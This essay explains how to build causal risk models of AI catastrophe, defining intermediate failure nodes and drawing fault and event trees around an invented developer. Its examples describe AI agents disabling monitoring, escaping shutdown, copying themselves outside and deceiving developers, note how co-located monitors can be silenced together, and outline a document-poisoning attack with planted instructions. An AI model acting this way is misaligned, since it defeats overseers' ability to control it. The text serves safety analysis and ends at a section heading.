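# Intermediate failure modes in causal models of AI catastrophe

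## What the models are for and how they are built

A causal risk model of AI catastrophe lays out, step by step, how an AI system could bring about a disaster, from the source of the danger to the final harm. Some models put a probability on each step, and others have no numbers. The disaster is usually something like human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

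People build these models mainly to judge safety work. A developer that trains its systems to be more honest, or installs software to monitor them, usually believes this makes catastrophe less likely. A causal model sets out the specific failures that lie between the safety work and the catastrophe, so that other people can examine that belief one step at a time.

### Why nobody can check the claim directly

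People usually test a precaution by comparing outcomes with and without it. An insurer, for example, can compare fires in buildings with and without sprinklers. AI catastrophe has no past cases to compare, and waiting for the first would defeat the purpose of taking precautions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that researchers can fully observe loss of control only after a system is already beyond reliable containment or shutdown, when it may be too late for prevention.

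Laboratory experiments provide only limited evidence about AI catastrophe. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. The studies examined properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself to other machines. None scored high on external validity, the extent to which a result carries over from the test to real use. The reviewers suspect that no responsible experiment could score high for the most dangerous properties. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and not a probability.

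Nuclear engineers had a similar problem. When a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), American commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. The team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The expected number of melts in 200 reactor-years was about 0.01 at that rate and about 0.1 at ten times that rate, so the absence of melts gave little evidence for one rate over the other. The team wrote that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured".

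Rasmussen's team got its estimate by breaking the accident into parts. If a pipe bursts and the reactor loses its coolant, the core will almost never melt unless the emergency cooling also fails. These plants had no known core melts, but pumps and valves do fail, and engineers had data on how often.

### One failure in the middle

The same move works on a claim about AI safety. Suppose someone says that a monitoring system lowers the risk of catastrophe. Between the monitoring and the catastrophe we can place a specific failure: an AI agent, meaning a system that acts over many steps with little supervision, carries a harmful plan through without anyone stopping it. The original claim then becomes two:

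- the monitoring makes that failure rarer;
- that failure makes catastrophe likelier.

People can look for evidence on each claim separately. To learn whether monitoring makes the failure rarer, researchers can run agents in a contained setting with and without the monitor and count the failures. Whether the failure makes catastrophe more likely is harder to establish, and the evidence will be more indirect, such as past incidents, analysis of what the agent could reach, and expert judgement. The split therefore moves much of the original difficulty into the claim about what follows the failure, where everyone can at least see it.

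Some notation makes the two claims exact. Let M mean that the safety measure is in place, F that the failure happens and C that catastrophe happens. A conditional probability, written P(F | M), is the probability of F given M. The claims are then:

P(F | M) < P(F | no M)

P(C | F) > P(C | no F)

Both have to be true as causal claims. For example, careless management might cause many failures of this kind and separately raise the chance of catastrophe. Failure and catastrophe would then tend to occur together even if preventing the failure did nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

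The measure must also not raise the risk of catastrophe by another route. For example, monitoring software that can read every machine in a company might also give a human thief a way to steal the AI model. If the thief then caused a catastrophe, the agents' failure would have played no part in it. A route that avoids the intermediate failure is a bypass path. Bypass paths limit how much good the measure can do even when it doesn't affect them, because catastrophe can still happen through them.

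Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply this discipline to whole chains of events. They ask for a separate empirical or theoretical argument at every step, since evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. They note that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from that chain, but a claim about overall risk must also consider alternative routes to catastrophe. By this standard, an experiment in which a monitor catches most harmful plans may be excellent evidence that monitoring makes the failure rarer, but still leave open whether catastrophe has become much less likely.

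### An invented example, and the words for its parts

A hypothetical developer runs AI agents inside its own company for a year. The agents write code, manage computers and help train new models, so they have wide access to the company's systems. During the year, an agent may pursue a seriously harmful plan that nobody authorised, and the developer may fail to stop it in time. This could lead to catastrophe, but the plan could also fail for other reasons.

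The opening of the invented example resembles real events. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a series of incidents, disclosed by leading developers between May and September 2026, in which agents kept acting after reaching the limits of their authorisation. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated the largest case as an early warning of loss of human control. These incidents make the example's opening more plausible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such conduct would end in catastrophe.

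Safety engineers have standard words for most of the parts. A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, a definition close to the one in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how safety engineering might inform safety arguments for advanced AI. In the invented example, the agents' skill at breaking into computers is a hazard, and so is any tendency they have to deceive their operators. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) grants that separating hazards from other sources of risk is somewhat subjective, and chooses to count a model's capabilities as hazards when they are dual-use, meaning that the same skill can serve good and bad ends.

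A *failure mode* is a specific way in which an AI system, or the arrangements around it, goes wrong. The invented example contains both kinds, since an agent pursues a harmful plan and the company does not stop it in time. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a more technical example. Developers often train a system by rewarding the answers that human reviewers prefer. If this also rewards answers that trick the reviewers, it may produce deceptive alignment, in which the system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

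A *safety measure* is a technical action that makes a failure mode rarer or stops it from leading to harm. Touzet and colleagues group these measures by whether they apply before or after a critical event, the moment when people lose effective control of a powerful agent. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings belong before the event because they might help prevent it. Plans for a coordinated shutdown belong after it and limit the damage. In the invented example, training that makes harmful plans less common and monitoring that catches such plans in progress act at different points and need different evidence.

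The *final outcome*, where the model ends, is the catastrophe itself or a state that makes it nearly certain. A *pathway* is one causally ordered sequence of events from a hazard to the final outcome. In a diagram of the pathway, each event is a *node*, a variable that can take different values. In the simplest diagrams, each node has only two values. For example, an agent either does or does not pursue a seriously harmful plan during the year. An *intermediate node* represents a failure mode that lies between a safety measure and the final outcome.

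An *arrow* from one node to another represents the causal claim that changing the first node would change the probabilities at the second. Conditional probabilities measure the size of that effect. For the invented developer, one of them is the probability of failing to stop an agent in time, given that the agent is pursuing a seriously harmful plan. The condition matters because an agent capable of forming such a plan may also be good at hiding it, so the developer's record of catching ordinary software faults could be a poor guide to this probability.

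### Capability and risk

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems, can measure a hazard, such as a model's skill at finding weaknesses in software, but not how likely or how severe the resulting harm would be. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than as its output.

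Much current practice assesses what AI models can do without tracing how those capabilities would lead to harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) observe that leading AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but not for the risk itself. Such thresholds don't account for who would use a capability, against what target, or how harm would follow. Uuk and colleagues find that many evaluations in the literature on loss of control similarly report performance without connecting it to the risk.

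Some evidence suggests that the omission matters. When Huang and colleagues tested 13 advanced models in simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely, while Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to loss-of-control failures. The researchers attribute the difference to how well each model evaded monitoring. Simulations cannot establish failure rates in real deployments, but this result is a reason to be wary of ranking how dangerous models are by their capability scores alone.

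Tests that measure bad behaviour directly also need careful interpretation. A benchmark may report how often agents exceed their limits within a fixed number of steps. As *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* explains, a high rate could come from agents that keep attempting forbidden actions, from a boundary that lets too many attempts through, or from both. The invented example has separate nodes for the attempts and the weak boundary. The developer might reduce the attempts through better training, but would need tighter access controls to fix the boundary.

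Capability scores are still useful. If the agents cannot do something that a pathway requires, that pathway is closed, at least for now. Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores as key risk indicators, measurable quantities from which experts estimate a number inside the model. The finished model could then let us say, for example, that if a system scores above a certain level, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed a billion dollars. That conclusion depends on every step in the causal account linking the score to the damage.

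### Acute risk and the "acute risk period"

A probability of catastrophe means little without a stated period and set of systems. Rasmussen's team estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor per year, which amounts to 1 in 200 per year across the hundred reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

*Acute risk* is the probability of catastrophe within a stated, limited period. For the invented developer, it is the probability that its agents cause a catastrophe during the year. This excludes harm that builds up slowly, which some people worry about at least as much. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how humanity could, without a single disastrous day or year, hand over one decision after another to AI systems and depend on them more and more, until it could not realistically take the decisions back.

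A causal model that covers a fixed period can also miss a catastrophe whose cause falls within that period. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an AI model that Google DeepMind runs inside the company, and describes how such a model could weaken the company's safety infrastructure, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on AI too much. A successor could later exploit the weakness. If the successor arrived the following year, the catastrophe would not count towards the first year's acute risk, even though its cause arose in that year. The builder of the causal model can choose a longer period, or can treat the weakened infrastructure as the endpoint if it already makes catastrophe very likely. The builder should state this choice openly because it changes the risk estimate.

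The similar phrase "acute risk period" refers instead to a stretch of history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, used it in a 2017 account of its strategy. MIRI (2017) was concerned that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, might carry a significant chance of existential catastrophe within a few decades. It argued that humanity would first have to end this period, probably with the help of new technology, and only then make irreversible decisions about the long-term future. The LessWrong wiki's *Acute Risk Period* more broadly covers all of history during which civilisation could be destroyed, whether by nuclear war or by AI.

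On either usage, the period ends when the world has become safe enough, and nobody knows when that will be. The phrase is useful for discussing strategy, but a claim that some measure lowers "the risk in the acute risk period" has no definite numerical meaning without an assumption about how long the period will last.

### From reactors to AI

The methods behind these models came to the nuclear industry from the United States Department of Defense and NASA. Rasmussen's team combined fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, with event trees, which follow an initial failure forward to its possible results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's study as the first large-scale use of the two techniques to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

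Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, recounts in an article also called *The Reactor Safety Study* that a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but found some of the calculations "indefensible", and faulted the executive summary for ignoring the uncertainty in its probabilities. The commission disavowed the summary two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, which involved a small loss of coolant and errors by the operators. The study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Its account of how reactors fail seems to have held up better than its confident presentation of the numbers.

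Researchers began to draw comparable maps for AI in the 2010s. ASI-PATH, an early example, modeled how an artificial superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. MIRI's 2017 strategy followed a similar logic without probabilities. MIRI started from a good long-run future, asked what would most likely have to come before it, and repeated the question until it reached research that people could do at the time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) examined how AI development could lead to human extinction and how various technical research directions might reduce that risk. MTAIR, a larger map of the assumptions behind AI catastrophe, soon followed.

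Quantitative methods designed for today's AI systems are more recent. Murray and colleagues published one in December 2025 and tested it most extensively on cyberattacks, where they could express harm in dollars. They also intend it for loss of control, but have much less experience using it for that. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report that the field has no consensus on what the state of the art is.

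One reason is that the older methods assume analysts can identify most of the ways a system might fail before it does. Rasmussen's team could use physics to do this. A large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, and the team knew which physical processes could melt it, so it could screen thousands of possible accidents and keep the few that mattered. Nobody has yet established that every pathway to AI catastrophe must pass through a single event, so the people who build these models have less to guide their choice of final outcome and intermediate failures.

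## Defining the final outcome and the failures that precede it

Modelers usually do best to define the final outcome first, because it determines which intermediate failures belong in the model. This outcome can be human extinction, a point of no return, or a threshold of harm taken from a law. A model can also have several final outcomes, as MTAIR does.

### Where the model ends

Extinction is easy to define and recognise, but a model that ends there has to cover every step between an agent's first serious misbehaviour and the death of every human, and there is hardly any evidence about the later steps. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin observes that people who warn of a sudden AI takeover rarely describe how it would physically happen, and mostly treat catastrophe as the default result once a superintelligent AI exists. Chin therefore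 based the pathway on a fictional scenario in which the AI makes bioweapons and builds drones.

A *point of no return* is an earlier state from which catastrophe is very likely and recovery very unlikely, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Ending the model there removes the most speculative steps, but somebody then has to judge whether recovery is still possible, which depends on future events. The Chilean coup of September 1973, which Chin compares with sudden loss of control, shows how hard this judgment is. The military overthrew an elected government and ended 46 years of democratic rule. An observer in 1974 might reasonably have called the coup a point of no return, but the dictatorship ended after 17 years.

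The builder can instead define the point by an observable event, such as copies of an AI system running for 30 days on computers that neither its developer nor any government can switch off. This is easier to verify, but it is only a proxy outcome (a measurable stand-in for the final one), because somebody might later find a way to switch the copies off.

Legal thresholds are lower and easier to count. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. AGORA is an online archive of AI laws and policies, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It concerns "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying such a model,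 will contribute materially to one of two results: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
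- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Small differences in wording change which incidents a causal model would include. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the threshold, although Jackson and colleagues mention only deaths when they summarise the law. The definition also depends on how the harm comes about. A thief who stole an AI model and personally directed it in a billion-dollar cyberattack might well fall outside it, because a human supervised the attack and the model did not evade anyone's control. The required number of victims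 changed during drafting. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives it as more than 100, and the Assembly's September 2025 analysis gives the final figure of 50.

To use this definition as a final outcome, the model's builder has to replace the "risk" with the harmful event and specify a time period, since the statute sets none. The advantage is that governments and insurers already count deaths, injuries and losses. But we may learn little about extinction from modeling this outcome. A monitoring system might prevent most incidents that injure 60 people and still fail against an agent capable of killing everyone, because that agent could probably evade it.

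In the invented example, catastrophe will mean that the developer's agents bring about an irreversible loss of human control before the year ends.

### Tests for an intermediate node

Many phrases that name a worry about AI cannot serve as nodes. A failure mode is usable if it passes five tests:

- It is an event and not a topic. Chin uses a standard definition of an event as the "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances".
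- Two observers with the same complete records would agree whether it had happened.
- It has a time limit.
- It lies on a named pathway, so the builder can state what would happen next and how that could end in catastrophe.
- A safety measure can change how likely it is.

If two experts put the chance of some failure at 1% and 20%, they may disagree about the world, or they may have different failures in mind. The first two tests are meant to rule out that misunderstanding. The time limit matters because almost any failure becomes likely over a long enough period. The last test concerns the purpose of the model. An earthquake that cuts the power to a data centre may belong in the model as a background condition, but it fails this test because AI safety measures can't make earthquakes less likely.

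A failure can meet the tests even if no one notices it at the time. An agent may quietly copy a file, and the company may find out two years later or never. The copying still either happened or did not, and researchers can estimate its probability while allowing for the cases they miss.

### Four familiar phrases

"Misalignment", a mismatch between an AI system's aims and those of its developers, makes a poor node in a causal model because it has no date, people disagree about how large a mismatch has to be before it counts, and a slightly misaligned system may never harm anyone. The builder has to ask what a misaligned system would do. For the invented developer, a usable node is that during the year an agent, without any person's approval, takes at least one step in a plan to disable the company's monitoring, copy an AI model out of the company, sabotage the training of another model, or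 attack outside computers. This defines the "seriously harmful plan" of the invented example, but it excludes any harmful plan that nobody thought to list, however bad it is.

"Deceptive alignment" is harder to classify, because Touzet and colleagues treat it as a failure mode in one illustration and as a cause of a larger event in another. The first illustration uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which analysts record how each component of a system could fail, why, and with what effect. Here the component is the training that developers use to align the system, and the effect is that the system takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. Touzet and colleagues rate the chance of detecting this failure as extremely low, since successful deception is by definition not obvious. In the second illustration, they list deceptive alignment among the causes of people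 losing effective control of a powerful agent.

Both uses are legitimate, but deceptive alignment is a lasting condition of a system rather than an event with a date. Even two experts with complete access to the system might disagree about its aims, because developers can explain very little about why a model makes one decision over another.

SB 53's wording comes closer to defining a node. Developers must report each "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. One type of incident is a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. With a time period specified, this describes an event that either happens or doesn't. A modeller should drop the further condition in AGORA's text that the deception demonstrates materially increased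 catastrophic risk. If deception counts as a failure only when it raises the risk of catastrophe, the claim that the failure raises the risk is true by definition and can't be tested. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. These reports could eventually help people estimate how common such failures are, though they would cover only the deception that developers discover.

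"An agent acts outside its authorised scope" is nearly usable as a node. It is an event, tighter access controls can make it rarer, and observers can agree on whether it happened if the company has written down what each agent may do. It still needs a time limit. It also needs a threshold for seriousness, since an agent that opens the wrong folder by mistake has also left its scope. If nearly all the cases are slips like this, we learn little about catastrophe by counting them. A better version is "During the year, an agent keeps trying to reach an account, machine or network after a control has refused it access." Even this node may need to be split later, because a safety measure could remove the harmless cases and leave the dangerous ones.

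People use "loss of control" to mean several things. Touzet and colleagues treat it as an intermediate event in a diagram, followed by its consequences. Chin uses it for two categories of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as close to a final outcome, because regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. SB 53 makes loss of control a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but does not define the term.

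A builder who uses the same phrase for an intermediate node and the final outcome has drawn an arrow from an event to itself. The invented example therefore needs a separate description for each. The intermediate node could be that an agent, or a copy of it, is still running an hour after the company orders it to stop. In the final outcome, nobody has a realistic way to stop it.

### Causes, capabilities and indicators

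Suppose one of the invented developer's agents breaks into the server that runs the monitoring software and switches the software off. The break-in is a failure mode. Its cause might be training that rewarded agents for finishing tasks by any means. The agents' skill at breaking into computers is a capability, and their score on a hacking benchmark is an indicator of that skill.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine changing one and keeping everything else the same. If the developer trained its agents to do badly on that one benchmark, the server would be just as exposed, so the score is only an indicator. Removing the skill would block this pathway, but an agent can have the skill for years without breaking into anything. Correcting the training might also have prevented this break-in, but another agent could still break in for a different reason, such as instructions from an outside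 attacker. A model that includes the faulty training therefore needs separate nodes for the training and the break-in.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adds the idea of an *affordance*, which is an input, configuration or feature of the surroundings that lets a system act. Passwords and internet connections are examples. Affordances are worth separating from capabilities because a developer can often remove a password in minutes, whereas removing a skill from a trained model is much harder.

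Wisakanto and colleagues also distinguish between harm caused when an AI system succeeds at something people don't want and harm caused when it fails at something they do want. Standard measures such as accuracy detect many of the failures. Harmful successes are harder to test for, because nobody can specify in advance all the ways a system might achieve a goal. Wisakanto and colleagues expect these successes to cause the larger harms. The break-in is a success in this sense, since the agent competently did what it set out to do. A builder who looks for failure modes only among malfunctions would miss it.

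### What a pathway has to name

A node that passes the tests still needs a place in a sequence. Touzet and colleagues give a list of what a well-formed scenario, their word for a pathway, should name. Applied to the invented developer, it might look like this:

- The initiating hazard or threat: agents that are skilled at breaking into computers and sometimes pursue aims nobody gave them.
- The conditions that have to hold beforehand: the agents can reach the server that runs the monitoring software, and nobody reviews their work overnight.
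- The intermediate events in causal order, including what people do as well as the state of the technical systems: an agent switches off the monitoring, the engineer on duty takes the silence for a software fault, and the agent copies itself to outside computers.
- The places where existing barriers may succeed or fail: the server's access controls, an alarm that should sound when monitoring stops, and limits on outgoing data.
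- The final harm: an irreversible loss of human control.

Writing down the conditions and barriers is probably the most useful part, since short accounts of AI catastrophe tend to leave them out. Here, the list shows a human error in an otherwise technical story. Training the engineer on duty, or changing what the alarm looks like, might help more than training the agents further. The list also shows that the pathway so far has no steps between copying an agent to outside computers and an irreversible loss of control, though the two are far apart.

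### Tracing forwards and backwards

Wisakanto and colleagues look for missing steps by tracing each pathway in both directions. In *forward chaining*, they start with a capability, a body of knowledge or an affordance of the AI system and ask what it could lead to. One of their examples runs from advanced reasoning to exploiting a security flaw, then to disrupting critical infrastructure, and finally to harming society. In *backward chaining*, they start with the harm and ask what it would require. They trace mass manipulation of a society back to advanced psychological modelling, and trace that back to sophisticated reasoning combined with knowledge of human behaviour.

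Psychological modelling, the example from backward chaining, is a capability, so it needs more work before it can serve as a node. Backward chaining often produces capabilities because people naturally answer "what would this require?" with a skill. The builder then has to ask what a system would do with the skill, when, and to whom.

A complete pathway in their framework has six elements. They illustrate them with an AI system that looks up documents to answer questions:

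1. The system has the capability to add outside documents to its own store of knowledge.
2. This creates a hazard, that an attacker could plant a document containing hidden instructions.
3. In an intermediate step, the system takes in and stores the planted document.
4. The danger spreads when the system recalls the document during ordinary work and follows the instructions. They call mechanisms of this kind *propagation operators*.
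5. The system forwards confidential data to someone who should not have it, which is the last hazard before the harm.
6. The harm falls on people's privacy and security.

In the invented example, forward chaining from the agents' access to the monitoring server quickly reaches the point where an agent is copied out of the company, then stalls. Backward chaining from the final outcome fills some of the gap. For people to lose control of the agent permanently, its copies would need computing power for a long time. Somebody would have to pay for that power, or the agent would have to steal it, and the companies that rent out computers would have to fail to notice or be unable to respond. This gives the model a new node, in which copies of the agent obtain enough outside computing power to keep running for a month. The node matters in practice because the people best placed to prevent it work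 at cloud companies, not at the developer.

Wisakanto and colleagues also look for pathways that neither direction has suggested. They take one property of the system at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. They then examine pairs of properties. Hacking skill and a password to the monitoring server may each be tolerable alone, but an agent with both could disable the monitoring.

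### Sudden and gradual loss of control

Chin's method in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* is quicker. The builder writes down one hazard, one event and one consequence, then draws a flowchart of an example. For a biological attack, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. If the builder can't name the event, the causal model is probably also missing its intermediate failures.

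For some risks the event is missing for a better reason. Chin gives these entries for two forms of loss of control:

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AI with superintelligent capabilities | AIs with general capabilities |
| Event | AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | AI displaces human labour |
| Consequence | Human extinction | Humans lose autonomy |

The sudden pathway suits a model of acute risk, at least in form, because a single system takes particular actions that either happen within the year or don't. In the gradual pathway, no single agent causes the outcome. Companies widely adopt capable AI, people lose their jobs to it, and eventually they cannot afford to meet their basic needs.

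"AI displaces human labour" describes a process that may advance a little every year. The model's builder could turn it into a node by setting a threshold, such as half of working-age adults being unable to find paid work. Observers could agree on whether society had crossed that threshold, but the year it did so would be hardly more dangerous than the year before.

Let D be how much society depends on AI at the start of a given year. A model of acute risk treats D as fixed and estimates P(C | D), the probability of catastrophe during that year given D. With gradual loss of control, however, most of the danger comes from D growing from year to year, and the model's risk estimate could stay low every year while D rose steadily. Representing this danger requires a model that projects D over many years and estimates whether people could still reduce it.

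Other cases combine gradual and acute causes. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the leading American stock indices fell, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value, and rebounded within half an hour. One large sell order, followed by selling from high-frequency trading algorithms, set off the fall. Chin uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the move to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. A model of acute risk could have included the sell order and the algorithms' reaction, with the extent of automated trading as a given. Such a model would have been useful for deciding whether to install an emergency halt, but not whether to automate so much trading.

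The safety measures for the two pathways also differ. For the sudden pathway, Chin proposes acting mostly before the event, such as by halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Acting that early is hard on the gradual pathway because people mostly want capable AI, so Chin looks to later measures, such as managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their needs. Monitoring individual agents would do little to achieve either of these aims.

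### How finely to divide, and how much to cover

A builder can nearly always divide a node further. Take the invented developer's failure to stop a harmful plan in time. It could fail because the monitor raises no alarm, because an alarm sounds but staff respond too late, or because staff respond in time but the shutdown doesn't work. Write *a* for the probability of no alarm, *b* for the probability of a late response given an alarm, and *c* for the probability that the shutdown fails given an alarm and a timely response. Then:

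P(the plan is not stopped) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

The three parts are easier to observe than the whole. Engineers can test the monitor on staged attacks, time the staff in drills and practise the shutdown. But the builder now needs three estimates instead of one, and all three must apply to agents that are pursuing a harmful plan and may be trying to avoid being stopped.

The number of possible correlations between parameters grows quickly as a model gets bigger. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45 (n parameters form n(n − 1)/2). Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data could support very detailed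 models, and worried that the detail would make weak estimates look accurate.

Analysts can sensibly stop dividing an event into steps when the evidence about the steps is no better than the evidence about the whole. It is worth dividing "the plan is not stopped" because drills can provide evidence about each step. Splitting "an irreversible loss of control follows" into ten steps would produce ten guesses, although writing the steps down might still reveal a missing safety measure. Wisakanto and colleagues make estimation easier by asking assessors for broad bands of likelihood, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

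Dividing one pathway also leaves less effort for finding others. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that assessors of complex systems can rarely have both depth and breadth, and they choose breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems right for a first model of a new system, but a developer choosing between two monitor designs probably needs depth.

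However many pathways the builder finds, others will be missing. Chin acknowledges that each flowchart shows one scenario and that other plausible ones exist. If L means that catastrophe comes about by one of the listed pathways, then:

P(C) ≥ P(L)

The combined probability of the listed pathways is therefore a lower bound on the risk, provided that the estimates are sound. The total could exceed the true risk if the builder has overestimated the probabilities, or has added them up when some of the pathways overlap.

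Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds of this kind. These bounds are useful for comparing safety measures or finding the most dangerous pathway on the list, but much less useful for showing that a system is safe enough, which requires an upper bound. There is no agreed standard for when a list is long enough, and loss of control has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of cyberattackers' techniques. Even with that catalogue, cybersecurity analysts' coverage is partial.

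Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin in the estimate for unforeseen risks. The size of that margin is a matter of judgement, and for loss of control it could easily matter more than any of the probabilities in the model.

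## Drawing the links between measures, failures and outcomes

Once the outcome and the failures are clearly defined, the builder has to connect them. Jackson and colleagues list fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams among the possible forms, and find no consensus on which form suits which AI risk. The choice is hard to undo later, and comparing results is difficult when two groups draw the same scenario in different forms. The example of the invented developer's year is small enough to draw in several forms, which makes the differences easier to see.

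### A chain

The simplest drawing is a line of three events. An agent pursues a seriously harmful plan (H), the company fails to stop it in time (U), and people irreversibly lose control (C). We read it from left to right and multiply:

P(C by this route) = P(H) × P(U | H) × P(C | H and U)

A chain is best for explaining where a safety measure acts. Better training lowers P(H), monitoring lowers P(U | H), and a cloud company that checks who rents its machines lowers P(C | H and U). Because the three numbers multiply, halving any one halves the risk from this route. But a chain cannot represent the different ways the company might fail to stop the plan, or any other route to the outcome.

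### Fault trees

To draw a fault tree, the builder puts the final outcome at the top (the "top event") and works downwards, at each level writing what would have been enough to cause the event above. Logic gates join the causes. Below an AND gate, every cause has to occur. Below an OR gate, one is enough. For the invented developer:

- People irreversibly lose control of the agents. This requires all of the following (AND):
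  - an agent pursues a seriously harmful plan;
  - the company fails to stop it in time, for at least one of these reasons (OR):
    - the monitor raises no alarm;
    - staff respond too late;
    - the shutdown doesn't work;
  - nobody outside the company regains control.

If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it. At an OR gate, we multiply the probabilities that each cause does *not* occur and subtract the result from 1. When the causes' probabilities are small, the answer is close to their sum.

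The choice of gate can matter more than any of the numbers in a fault tree. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches are convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight OR targeted delivery to persuadable voters OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. Without brackets, this could mean that amplification alone would destabilise the election or that it would do so only if the fakes were also convincing, and a finished tree has to specify which.

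Fault trees are most useful for finding *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event. The invented tree has three. Each contains the harmful plan, the failure of outsiders to regain control, and one of the three reasons the company didn't stop the plan. Touzet and colleagues suggest prioritizing these combinations when deciding what to quantify and what to fix.

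Suppose the developer adds a second monitor. The cut set that contained one silent monitor now contains two, so it should occur less often. But if both monitors run on the same server, an agent can silence them both by switching off the server, and this single event replaces the two in the cut set. The second monitor then reduces the risk much less than it seemed to. An ordinary fault tree reveals this kind of weakness well, but it doesn't show the order of events or how long they take.

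### Event trees

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from an initiating event to its possible outcomes. Here the initiating event is an agent's first step in a harmful plan, and the tree branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. As before, *a* is the probability that no alarm sounds, *b* that staff respond too late to an alarm, and *c* that the shutdown fails after a timely response.

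| Branch | Probability of the branch | Probability of irreversible loss of control on that branch |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | a | d₁ |
| Alarm, but a late response | (1 − a)b | d₂ |
| Alarm and timely response, but the shutdown fails | (1 − a)(1 − b)c | d₃ |
| Alarm, timely response and working shutdown | (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) | 0 |

We multiply along each branch, then add up the branches that end in the same outcome:

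P(C | H) = a·d₁ + (1 − a)b·d₂ + (1 − a)(1 − b)c·d₃

The three values of *d* will probably differ. If an alarm has sounded, the company can warn cloud providers even when its own shutdown fails, so d₃ should be lower than d₁. The fault tree above doesn't show this difference because it has only one event for the failure of outsiders.

An event tree suits analysts who want to know what could follow once a failure has begun, including outcomes short of catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a developer releasing a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. Depending on what attackers and defenders do, the outcomes in their tree range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid. They note that analysts often combine event trees with fault trees, placing a fault tree under each safeguard to estimate how likely it is to fail. A *bow-tie* diagram joins the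 two at a single critical event, with the causes on the left and the consequences on the right.

### Bayesian networks

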